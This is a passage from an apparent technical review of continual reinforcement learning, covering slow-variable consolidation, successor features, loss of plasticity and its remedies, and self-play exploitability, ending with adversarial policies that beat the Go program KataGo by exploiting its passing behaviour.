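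Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

where Cₖ is the size of the kth beaker and gₖ the width of the tube after it. In the tuned version, the beakers double in size and the tubes halve in width at each step, which makes each beaker about four times slower than the one before.

This slows learning somewhat. Suppose the fast estimate keeps its rate of 0.3 but also moves 6% of the way towards a slow estimate at each step, while the slow estimate moves 1% of the way towards the fast one. Ten steps after the mean jumps, the fast estimate has covered 83% of the distance to the new mean, compared with 97% without the slow estimate. But if the old mean then returns, the fast estimate is off by only 10% of the jump five steps later, instead of 16%.

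A full chain retains old updates far longer than a single estimate does. The trace of an old update in the chain fades roughly as 1/√t, so about a tenth of it remains after 100 steps. In a single estimate with a learning rate of 0.1, only 0.003% would remain.

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) gave every Q-value in a 10-by-10 grid a chain of three variables. The reward moved between opposite corners every 10,000 episodes. After the first move, all the agents took a long time to find it. After later moves, the ordinary agent was still slow, but the agents with chains relearned much faster because their hidden variables still assigned value to the corner to which the reward had returned.

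Kaplanis and colleagues then alternately trained deep networks to balance a pole and to catch falling fruit, emptying the replay buffer at every switch. An agent with a chain of 30 variables for each weight relearned pole balancing quickly every time, whereas ordinary agents often failed to relearn it. The chain agent was sometimes slower at catching fruit in the first few rounds. In early trials on Atari games, chain agents struggled to match ordinary ones, and the researchers had not yet investigated why.

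PT-DQN, by Anand and Precup, learns at only two speeds. It adds a slowly changing "permanent" value to a "transient" one that quickly learns corrections for current conditions and then decays. Meinert and colleagues regard it as evidence that one agent can combine stability and plasticity, but only partial evidence, because the experiments were finite and the changes followed a schedule.

### Successor features

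Successor features apply when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state the agent reaches, r = φ · w, where φ lists the features and w their worth. The successor features of an action a in state s are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent will meet if it takes that action and then follows a given policy:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Multiplying by the weights gives the Q-value:

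Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Rewards don't appear in ψ, so if the goal changes but the transitions and the policy stay the same, the agent only needs a new w to get correct values for that policy everywhere.

In the corridor, one feature can record arrival at T1 and the other arrival at T2. The weights are then (4, 2) before the change and (1, 2) after it. The agent only has to visit cell 1 to learn that the first weight has dropped to 1. Its predicted value for walking left from cell 3 then immediately falls from 3.24 to 0.81.

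However, the agent still turns the wrong way. Its successor features describe the old policy, which always goes left. If it steps right from cell 3 and then follows that policy, it turns back and reaches T1 on the fifth step, for a value of 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.66. The agent therefore values left at 0.81 and right at 0.66. The best route to the right is worth 1.62, but none of the agent's stored predictions describe that route.

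Generalised policy improvement fixes this if the agent has also stored successor features for a policy that always goes right. For each action, the agent computes a value under every stored policy and keeps the highest. It then picks the action whose kept value is highest.

| First step from cell 3, then policy | Features (T1, T2) | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then always left | (0.81, 0) | 3.24 | 0.81 |
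| Right, then always left | (0.66, 0) | 2.62 | 0.66 |
| Left, then always right | (0, 0.66) | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Right, then always right | (0, 0.81) | 1.62 | 1.62 |

After the change, the best value for going left is 1.31 and the best for going right is 1.62, so the agent turns right. If the successor features and weights are exact, this rule never does worse than any stored policy, because at every step the agent can continue with whichever policy has the highest predicted value.

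Without the second policy, new weights would correct the agent's choice only in cell 5, where one step right reaches T2. The agent would then have to relearn its successor features for the improved policy, which would correct its choice in cell 4. Two more rounds of relearning would correct cell 3 and then cell 2.

Successor features also work only if the designer or the network has found the right features. If none of them records whether the driver has bought toilet paper, no choice of w can express that errand. ψ predicts where the agent will go, so it becomes wrong if the bridge closes.

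### Testing successor features under drift

Chua and colleagues tested successor features in this harder case, where the transitions drift. Their first environment, Slippery Four Rooms, is a 3D building that the agent sees from a first-person view. Reaching a green box gives a reward of 1 and reaching a yellow box gives −1. The rewards swap after 5 million frames, and the agent goes through both versions twice. Meanwhile, the chance that a random action replaces the chosen one varies between 0 and 45%, following a noisy wave.

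The second environment consists of four simulated bodies (Half-Cheetah, Walker, Quadruped and Humanoid) that have to walk or run forward. The reward rule stays the same for all 2 million steps, but the body's mass changes every ten episodes. The agents can't observe the slipperiness or the mass directly, and they get no signal when either changes.

The researchers added different protections to two standard model-free agents, DQN for the rooms and TD3 for the bodies. To increase plasticity, they either gave the network a fresh last layer halfway through training or used continual backpropagation, which regularly resets the least useful units. To increase stability, they used either synaptic consolidation, usually with chains of nine variables, or a version of EWC that needs no task boundaries. They applied both stability methods to Q-values and to successor features, and averaged the results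 over five runs.

Methods that protect stability did better than methods that reset parameters in both environments. Continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on plain TD3, and its performance collapsed completely on Humanoid, the most complex body. Synaptic consolidation also did better than EWC. Consolidating successor features gave the best results overall, although on the simulated bodies this depended on how the mass changed. In the table, "severe" means the largest change the simulator could handle, "moderate" half of that, and "mild" a quarter.

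| Change in mass | Better target for synaptic consolidation |
|---|---|
| Periodic, mild | Generally Q-values |
| Periodic, moderate | Successor features on Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, Q-values on Quadruped and Walker |
| Periodic, severe | Successor features on all four bodies |
| Non-periodic wave, severe | Successor features on Half-Cheetah and Walker, Q-values on Quadruped and Humanoid |

The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the results under random drift that keeps returning towards an average. One passage describes the two targets as performing similarly, and another reports an advantage for successor features. Chua and colleagues attribute the weaker results under irregular drift to the mass being harder to predict.

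Two further checks support the role of slow variables. Chains of six or nine variables learned better than chains of three, and larger TD3 agents still did worse than consolidated successor features, so extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. When the researchers let the network learn which slower variables to use, it used the fastest of them most in the walking tasks, so a useful chain seems to need both fast and slow variables.

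The successor features in these experiments may not be accurate forecasts of individual features. Training compares only the product ψ · w with a target, so errors in one feature can cancel errors in another. The experiments also don't test generalised policy improvement, and the goal never changes in the walking tasks. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the quick response to a new goal that makes successor features attractive in the corridor.

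Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred adaptation from reward and didn't measure plasticity directly. This weakens their conclusion that stability is the main bottleneck. If the networks hadn't lost any plasticity, resets could only destroy useful knowledge. The experiment shows that resets didn't help these agents, but not whether the agents already had enough plasticity.

Their consolidation step also requires plain gradient descent, because the chain relies on the slow variables taking much smaller steps than the fast ones. Adam, a popular training method, largely removes this difference by dividing each step by the typical size of recent ones. The main network can still use Adam, as it did in their walking experiments. The updates along the chain also have to run in sequence, and the full method trained more slowly than any of the others.

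### Abrupt, gradual and recurring changes

Chua and colleagues varied the size and pattern of the drift but didn't compare it with an abrupt change of the same size. Their rooms also combined gradual slipping with abrupt reversals of the reward. Even the mass changed at intervals rather than continuously. With episodes of up to 10,000 steps, a run could contain as few as 20 changes.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, did isolate the effect of abrupt change, though in image and text tasks without reinforcement learning. In one test, a network had to learn a new set of random labels for the same images in each task. When the tasks switched suddenly, its accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks. When Liu and Mou blended each task into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed almost perfect. Steps of 50% helped, but less. If agents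 respond similarly, gradual drift leaves less damage for resets to repair, which would fit the results on the walking bodies.

In experiments with abrupt changes, training methods designed to preserve plasticity did earn more reward than standard ones. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports this result for agents that switched at random between four miniature Atari games over 20 cycles. The researchers also shuffled the channels of the input image each time a game began, so games usually returned in a form that the old network couldn't use directly. These methods also earned more reward in other experiments with emulated arcade games.

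How suddenly conditions change does not determine whether old ones return. In Kaplanis and colleagues' experiment, the reward moved abruptly, but slow variables still helped because the reward kept returning to the same two corners. Yang and colleagues' walking robot also benefited from using its full history when its motors alternated between two strengths, but not after a large permanent loss of strength.

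Recurrence may also explain much of the advantage of stability in Chua and colleagues' experiments. A mass that drifts within fixed limits keeps returning to values near earlier ones, even when the drift isn't periodic. None of their tests moved the body permanently into a new range, where old knowledge would be least useful.

It also matters which part of the problem recurs. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) built an agent for tasks that share dynamics but differ in their reward functions. The agent continually fits a shallow model to its experience and plans with the latest version. This design prevents the model from forgetting, and the agent outperformed deep world models that used various protections against forgetting. Its advantage would shrink if the dynamics changed, because a model that fits all past experience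 equally well would average over conditions that no longer exist.

The experiments so far therefore support stability most clearly when useful conditions return, and plasticity when they don't. The effect of abruptness alone on reinforcement learning agents is less certain. To measure it, researchers could change a robot's mass by the same amount at different speeds, and compare runs in which the old mass returns with runs in which it never does. They would also need to test old skills during each transition. Meinert and colleagues warn of a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply as new training begins and later recovers, so tests at the end of each task can miss it.

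## Experiments: neural networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that has lost plasticity does badly on new tasks however much data it gets, whereas forgetting harms performance on old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify labelled photographs, starting with five classes and adding five more at a time, up to 100. They kept training it on all the earlier classes, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it did worse, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

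Reinforcement learning can cause this damage even when the environment never changes. A temporal-difference target, r + γV(s′), includes the network's own value estimate, so it changes as the network learns. The training data also change as the policy improves. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk on a floor with constant friction, using PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. The ant's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

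### Measuring plasticity

Poor reward alone doesn't show that a network has lost plasticity, because the agent may have collected bad data or face a harder task. Researchers therefore copy the network at some point in training, give the copy a new "probe" task, and see how much it learns in a fixed number of updates. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, define plasticity as the share of the initial loss that these updates remove:

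plasticity = (L_before − L_after)/L_before

The probe's targets are the network's current outputs, each with the sine of a random angle added. The square of such a sine averages 0.5, so every network starts with a squared-error loss of about 0.5. If the updates reduce the loss by 80%, to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. Plasticity can be negative when updates for different examples conflict and the loss rises.

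In an earlier probe, from *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), the network had 2,000 updates to fit a rapidly varying function made from a second, random network. The initial loss depended on how much the first network's predictions already varied, which made scores from different points in training harder to compare. The targets in both probes have no useful pattern, so the probes test whether a network can fit arbitrary corrections, which is not quite the same as learning a new skill.

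### Six proposed causes

The best-known suspected cause is inactive units. Most networks in these experiments use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and receives no training signal, so its weights stop changing. A unit whose sum is always positive still learns, but it only outputs the weighted sum, which makes the network less flexible.

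When the training targets change abruptly, the Adam optimizer can take steps so large that they kill units. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a slower running average of their size. After the change, the gradients jump and the slower average lags behind. With Adam's usual settings, a gradient that jumps from almost nothing to a steady size raises the steps to more than six times the learning rate within a dozen updates. When Lyle and colleagues repeatedly gave a set of images new random labels, these large steps switched off most of the ReLUs.

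A second possible cause is falling feature rank. The last hidden layer represents each input as a list of numbers, called features, and the rank is roughly how many of them vary independently. If all 512 units in a layer respond in the same proportions to every input, the rank is 1, and the output layer can only scale a single pattern up or down.

Growing weights can also slow learning. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals they receive, so doubling the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that doubling them also halves the gradient. With plain gradient descent, the step is then half as large and the weights are twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. Because weights tend to grow during training, learning can eventually stall.

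Gradients can shrink because old data dilute new data, regardless of the size of the weights. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, consider an agent that has fully fitted its replay buffer and then adds episode number k. The old data produce no gradient because the network already fits them, and the new episode makes up only 1/k of the buffer. The gradient is therefore 1/k of what the new episode would produce alone, or 0.1% when k is 1,000. A plain average behaves the same way, since its nth observation has a weight of 1/n. The result holds exactly only for the last step of an episode, where the target is just the reward. At earlier steps, the targets also move, which adds gradient. The result also doesn't show that the network has lost the ability to learn, because it might learn quickly from a buffer without the old data.

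Large value targets are a fifth possible cause. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict random numbers for a fixed set of images, with a constant added to every number. They then trained the networks on a new set of random numbers. The larger the constant in the first task, the worse the networks did on the second. Nothing changed during the first task, so large targets alone were enough to cause the damage. One direction in the networks' features seemed to represent the constant and dominate the rest. Value targets also grow as an agent improves. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a state approaches 100. In the worst case, value estimates diverge because an overestimate raises the next target, which raises the next estimate.

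The last of the six is overfitting to early data, and it led to the first of the remedies that many later experiments use.

### Resets against the primacy bias

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) overtrained an agent on its first experiences. The agent used SAC, a standard model-free method for robot control, to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After it had collected 100 transitions, the researchers updated it 100,000 times on those alone and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

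In a second experiment, SAC with nine updates per step also failed at this task. The researchers then gave all the data in its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings and fresh weights. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. This showed that the buffer held enough information, but the first network had been unable to learn from it.

The proposed remedy is to reset some or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Restarts in regret theory, by contrast, discard the data. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results. Atari scores are relative to human level, and robot scores are total rewards.

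| Agent | What a reset replaces | Steps between resets | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, robots, from physical measurements | Whole network | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robots, from images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when agents reused their data heavily. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance. They also rescued runs whose value estimates had diverged and had not recovered after hundreds of thousands of steps of ordinary training.

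Performance drops sharply after every reset. In an easy running task where resets brought no lasting benefit, SAC took a few thousand steps to recover. That is acceptable in a simulator, but an agent that controls a real machine or treats patients can't safely lose its skills every 200,000 steps. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new network on stored data before it acts, or phasing it in. Recovery also depends on keeping the buffer, since emptying it at each reset badly hurt performance. None of their tasks changed, so the old data stayed correct. After a goal change, a reset agent would retrain on outdated rewards as well as new ones, so resetting would not remove the interference-forgetting dilemma.

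### Recycling dormant neurons

A year later, *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) examined individual units. The researchers scored each unit by dividing its average output by the average for its layer, and called it dormant if the score was at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a dormant unit is at most a tenth as active as the average unit in its layer. In DQN, a standard agent for Atari games, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training.

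To find out why, the researchers trained a network to classify photographs. The number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the researchers shuffled the labels from time to time, jumping at each shuffle. The number also rose when DQN learned from a fixed dataset, where only the targets changed, and fell when the researchers fixed the targets too. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

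Dormant units mostly stayed dormant, and removing them didn't affect the agent's performance. But a network with many dormant units learned to imitate a good agent less well than a fresh network did.

Their remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. A recycled unit initially has no effect on the rest of the network, so the agent avoids the collapse in performance that follows a full reset. If the threshold for counting a unit as dormant is zero, recycling doesn't change the network's output. Across 17 Atari games, with four times the usual number of updates, DQN with ReDo beat DQN with resets or with weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. Recycling random or highly active units made performance collapse. The designer has to choose the threshold, and ReDo reduces the number of dormant units without eliminating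 them.

### Continual backpropagation

Earlier experiments had mostly followed agents learning one task. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on sequences of thousands of tasks, made from 1,000 classes of photograph. In each task, the network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 images for training and 200 for testing. Well-tuned networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates they were worse.

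Continual backpropagation replaces a few little-used units as training goes on. It estimates the usefulness u of each unit from its output h and its outgoing weights w:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01|h| Σ|w|

This is a moving average with a learning rate of 0.01. Units with small outputs or small outgoing weights score low because other units contribute more. At each step, a tiny fraction of each layer becomes due for replacement. With a fraction of 10⁻⁵ and 512 units, the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 updates. As in ReDo, the new unit has random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. Its usefulness also starts at zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn.

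The researchers also tested the ant on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with every new one. Adjusting Adam's settings to handle sudden changes helped a lot, but performance still declined after the first two changes. PPO with continual backpropagation and slight weight decay lost little or none of its ability to learn. Without the weight decay, its performance depended too heavily on the exact settings. Weight decay alone also reduced the decline, but it kept the weights so small that the policy couldn't settle on a good way of walking.

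This success seems to conflict with the slow-drift experiments of Chua and colleagues, where stability mattered more than plasticity and continual backpropagation generally didn't help. Their walking runs lasted 2 million steps, and at that point even standard PPO was still doing well on Dohare and colleagues' ant task. The comparison is loose because the agents differ, but Chua and colleagues' runs may have ended before their agents lost much plasticity.

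The results of Dohare and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that gradient descent can't sustain plasticity without a random component. In the image-pair tasks, weight decay alone kept improving performance for at least 5,000 tasks without any added randomness.

### Normalisation and newer remedies

Layer normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer's units so that, for each example, they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This makes units less likely to become always off or always on. In 2024 Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalisation with weight decay preserved plasticity very well in several artificial tasks and also improved agents on Atari games. In a normalised network, learning slows as the weights grow, and weight decay prevents that growth. This slowdown might help explain why Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse in a simple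 image task.

Sample weight decay, from Wu and colleagues, changes the data instead of the network. The chance of drawing a transition from the buffer is proportional to

max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

If T is a million steps, a transition from 500,000 steps ago is half as likely to be drawn as a new one. With w_min = 0, the probability of drawing the newest transition levels off at about 2/T, whereas it would keep shrinking in a growing buffer with uniform sampling.

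The method improved scores by 13.7% to 30.1%, with the largest gain on a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run, using five updates per step. As a check, the researchers reversed the sample weights so that old data counted for more. Gradients became smaller and the agent did worse than with uniform sampling. The best result on the humanoid task came from combining sample weight decay with "shrink and perturb", which shrinks all the network's weights and adds a little noise, so the two methods probably address different problems.

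Favouring recent data can hurt performance when old conditions return, as it did for Yang and colleagues' walking robot. Wu and colleagues didn't test recurring environments.

Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, work on the features instead. Their argument treats the output layer as a set of weights that chase a moving target. Along a direction in which the features have variance λ, their equations make the weight close its gap at a rate of 2λ. If the best weight moves at a steady speed v, the actual weight ends up trailing it by

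v/(2λ)

A direction with a tenth of the variance therefore lags ten times as far behind. If the total variance is fixed, the worst lag is smallest when the distribution is isotropic, meaning that every direction has the same variance. The researchers also prefer a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution because it rarely produces extreme feature values, which can disrupt the weights.

To enforce this, they project the features onto random directions and penalise any projection that doesn't look like a bell curve. They added the penalty to PQN, an agent that learns Q-values from many copies of a game in parallel. It improved learning in 51 of 57 Atari games, and the agent's features kept a higher rank with fewer dormant units. On a score that reflects both the speed of learning and the final result, the median gain was 138% and the mean was 889%, so some games must have improved far more than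 the median. Equalising the variances without enforcing the bell shape worked less well. PPO also improved, but by less.

The theory covers only a linear output layer on features whose variances stay fixed, but a deep network's features keep changing. The penalty could also hinder learning when a task needs highly structured features.

### Which cause matters?

All these remedies can raise reward, but we can't tell from the higher reward which cause they removed. A reset at once revives dead units, restores feature rank, shrinks weights, clears diverging value estimates and erases overfitting. ReDo is more selective, but it also supplies fresh random weights, which could help for other reasons.

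Correlations are even weaker evidence. If agents with many dormant units get less reward, the dormant units may be the cause. But a failing agent also sees a narrow range of situations, which may leave many units with nothing to respond to. Diverging value estimates could also cause both problems. A correlation can't distinguish these explanations, although a clear exception to it can rule out a simple one.

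Every popular statistic fails to track plasticity in some cases. In 2023 Lyle and colleagues compared weight size, feature rank and the number of dead units with plasticity on several small tasks. A statistic could correlate positively with plasticity in one task and negatively in another, and networks often lost plasticity without any dead units. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that shrinking gradients, dormant units, falling rank and growing weights each failed to explain the loss in some settings.

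Experiments that deliberately change one suspected cause provide better evidence. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, did this for dead units. The agents' early, image-processing layers kept their random starting weights, and only the later layers learned. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the inputs to the first trained layer lie close together and far from zero. A ReLU unit with random weights is then usually on for every screen or off for every screen. Subtracting the average screen centers the inputs around zero without changing the game.

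| Game and change | Live units out of 64 | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, unaltered | 3 to 6 | No training score of 18 within 50 million steps |
| Pong, average screen subtracted | 59 to 63 | Training score of 18 within 5 million steps |
| Breakout, usual learning rate | 9 to 26 | Higher scores |
| Breakout, learning rate divided by 49 | 36 to 46 | Lower scores |

The Pong result looks like strong evidence that dead units slow learning, but the Breakout result is evidence against this. Neither comparison isolates the effect of dead units. In Breakout, the very low learning rate can slow an agent down by itself. In Pong, subtracting the average also makes the inputs smaller, and well-centred inputs may speed up learning directly. In earlier work by Norton, agents of this type reached expert play in Pong with only three to eight live units after much longer training, so having few live units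 doesn't prevent an agent from playing well. Most of these comparisons used a single run per setting.

The count can also miss units that have stopped learning. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that ReDo couldn't restore learning in BRO-net, a newer network with layer normalisation and connections that skip layers. Its units could stay active after losing the capacity to learn, so the paper proposes checking their gradients instead of their activations. For teams of agents that learn together, *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) found that repair methods worked better when they selected units by "stagnation" rather than dormancy.

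*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether resets still help when a network hasn't lost plasticity. Large networks with all their connections developed many dormant units and very small gradients, and resets clearly improved them. Large networks with many connections missing had far less of both problems, and resets either didn't help them or made them slightly worse. This suggests that resets help mainly by restoring lost plasticity.

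Such tests, like the one in which Lyle and colleagues added a constant to the targets, can show that a cause is sufficient to do damage, but not how much of the damage in an ordinary agent comes from it. In 2024 Lyle and colleagues concluded that several mechanisms work independently, so blocking one does not stop the others, and that the most reliable training combines several remedies.

### Learning from noisy observations

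Most of the agents above trained in simulators with little or no noise. In October 2026, Bordne and Biedenkapp added noise to find out whether it does more harm when an agent loses plasticity. Noise that averages zero should cancel out over many samples if the agent weights early and late samples equally. An agent that overfits to its early data gives the early samples more weight, so its policy could end up fitting their noise. If so, remedies for plasticity loss should help more as the noise increases.

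They trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated tasks, walker-run (a two-legged robot) and the harder quadruped-run and humanoid-walk. In some runs they added random noise to the agent's observations, with a standard deviation of up to 0.05, and in others to its actions, with a standard deviation of up to 0.3. They compared plain SAC, SAC with layer normalisation, SAC with a full reset every 200,000 steps, and SAC with both. They ran each version five times with one, four and eight updates per step, and the comparison used whichever number had worked best.

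Even mild observation noise badly hurt plain SAC on the two harder tasks. The remedies improved final performance on both, especially quadruped-run, but not on walker-run. Averaged over the three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with observation noise, as predicted. Resets also helped when actions were noisy, but their advantage didn't grow with the noise.

Some of that growth may come from the scoring. Bordne and Biedenkapp scaled the scores so that a random agent gets 0 and the best version at the same noise level gets 1. Noise lowers the best achievable reward, so the same gap in reward becomes a larger gap in score when there is more noise. On humanoid-walk, all four versions ended up about equally good at the highest level of observation noise.

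Adding layer normalisation to resets made the results worse at every level of observation noise. Agents with resets alone eventually lost almost no plasticity between resets, while agents with both kept losing some after each reset. Remedies that work separately therefore don't always work better together, although combinations succeeded in Lyle and colleagues' experiments.

The probe results differed by task. On quadruped-run, most runs that never beat a random agent had lost nearly all their plasticity, and noise made such runs more common. On humanoid-walk, the link was weaker. Many agents failed under heavy noise with only a mild loss of plasticity, and some failed without any noise. On walker-run, noise left agents more plastic on average, and the more plastic agents did slightly worse. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that a little noise kept agents from settling too early on simple behaviour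 in this easy task.

They interpret the quadruped results as a vicious circle in which noise reduces plasticity and low plasticity makes learning fail. The data fit that account, but each point on their graphs plots a run's average plasticity against its final score, and the graphs combine runs with and without resets. Resets could raise plasticity and scores independently. An agent might also fail first and lose its plasticity afterwards.

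Under the heaviest observation noise, agents on the harder tasks lost most of their plasticity very early in training. On quadruped-run, plain SAC's value estimates also diverged and never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp therefore conclude that for SAC in noisy environments, keeping value estimates stable matters more than avoiding overfitting to early samples. There was no comparable divergence on humanoid-walk, so this explanation applies mainly to quadruped-run.

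Resetting an agent restores lost plasticity, and it also helps against noise. For a single estimate, more noise calls for a lower learning rate, which means less plasticity. But a reset agent relearns from its whole buffer, so it can average the noise over all of that data instead of relying too heavily on its first few samples. It gets its plasticity from the fresh weights and its stability from the old data. This works as long as the old data still describe the environment, which they always did in these experiments because neither the goal nor the level of noise changed during a run.

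## Adversarial tests of agents trained by self-play

When an agent plays a game, its opponent is part of the environment. A new opponent can make the agent's value estimates wrong even though the rules and the goal stay the same. Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned by self-play, which means playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves, so they have faced only opponents that play much as they do. Researchers test how such an agent copes with a different opponent by training a second agent solely to beat it.

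### How self-play makes its own training data

The most thoroughly tested example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains the training loop in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are plausible and how likely each player is to win. Tree search then simulates many continuations and compares their estimated values, which yields better moves than the network would choose alone. KataGo plays against itself this way, and the network trains to predict the search's moves and the winner. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games for the next round of training.

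Self-play needs no human games, and the opponent is always about as strong as the agent. But the agent trains only on positions that arise when its copies play each other. By autumn 2026, the public training run of KataGo had collected about 5.4 billion rows of data from 106 million games, while Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. The network has to generalise to the rest, and its estimates are reliable only for positions that resemble those in its own games. If it misjudges an unusual formation, both copies make the same error. Neither then has a reason to steer towards that formation, so the error can survive much more self-play.

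### What ideal self-play guarantees

Go is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its equilibrium strategy gets, on average, at least the score it would get if both sides played perfectly, against any opponent, including ones it has never faced.

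Exploitability measures how far an agent falls short of this. For a policy π,

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

where u(π′, π) is the average score of an opponent π′ against π, and v is that opponent's score when both sides play perfectly. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses a version averaged over both players, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

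In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can play paper every time. An agent that plays rock half the time and each of the other two moves a quarter of the time has an exploitability of 0.25. If it plays each move a third of the time, no opponent can gain anything.

Suppose an agent starts with rock and trains only to beat its latest copy. It switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and the cycle repeats. Every version beats the one before it, but every version has an exploitability of 1. The version that plays scissors has also forgotten how to beat rock, which the paper version could do. Training did not preserve that skill because the latest opponent no longer played rock.

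Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, instead has the agent respond to the whole record of past play. After one round of rock, paper is the best reply for two rounds, and then scissors becomes equally good. If the agent switches whenever two moves tie, it plays rock once, paper twice, and then scissors, rock and paper three times each. These 12 rounds contain four rocks, five papers and three scissors. An opponent who knew only those proportions could gain at most 1/12 of a point per game, and that gain keeps shrinking as play continues.

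This guarantee applies to the average of all the agent's strategies, not to its latest one, and it holds only if each reply is the best possible. In a large game, a deep network finds only approximately best replies, and a program that plays with its newest network doesn't play the average strategy.

### Leagues of past opponents

A league approximates fictitious play by keeping past opponents in training. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) learns from games against three pools of opponents. The first is a league of fixed size, where a new version of the agent replaces the lowest-rated member if its rating is higher. The second contains versions saved throughout training, and the third contains hand-made players with typical human weaknesses. A league that keeps only its best members gradually loses weak and unusual players, so the other two pools help keep them in the training data.

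A related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing agents and adds it to the population. In a test reported in *Reinforcement Learning* in 2026, researchers froze trained agents and trained an "exploiter" against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. Against agents trained with independent PPO, where each player learns for itself, the exploiter succeeded 96% of the time on one side of the game and 91% on the other. League training and PSRO helped make agents harder to exploit.

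Other methods change the learning rule, and two recent ones do this by pulling the policy towards a reference policy. The reference is uniformly random play in one method and a moving average of the agent's own parameters in the other. The moving average acts as a slow variable, much like those in the synaptic consolidation experiments, and keeps the agent from adapting too closely to its latest opponent.

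Some researchers expected these precautions to matter less in Go. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games become more transitive as skill rises, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C. Cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors would then affect beginners but not a program as strong as KataGo.

### Training an agent to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by attacking the strongest KataGo network of the time. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights.

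The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play it would have used its own. A beginner would lose every game against a full-strength opponent, so the researchers started with an early version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a later version, and eventually they gave KataGo more and more search.

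The first attack got KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo trained under computer rules that count stones still on the board even if human players would agree that they were dead. Once KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. It beat the version without search in 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move, but won 1.2% of the games.

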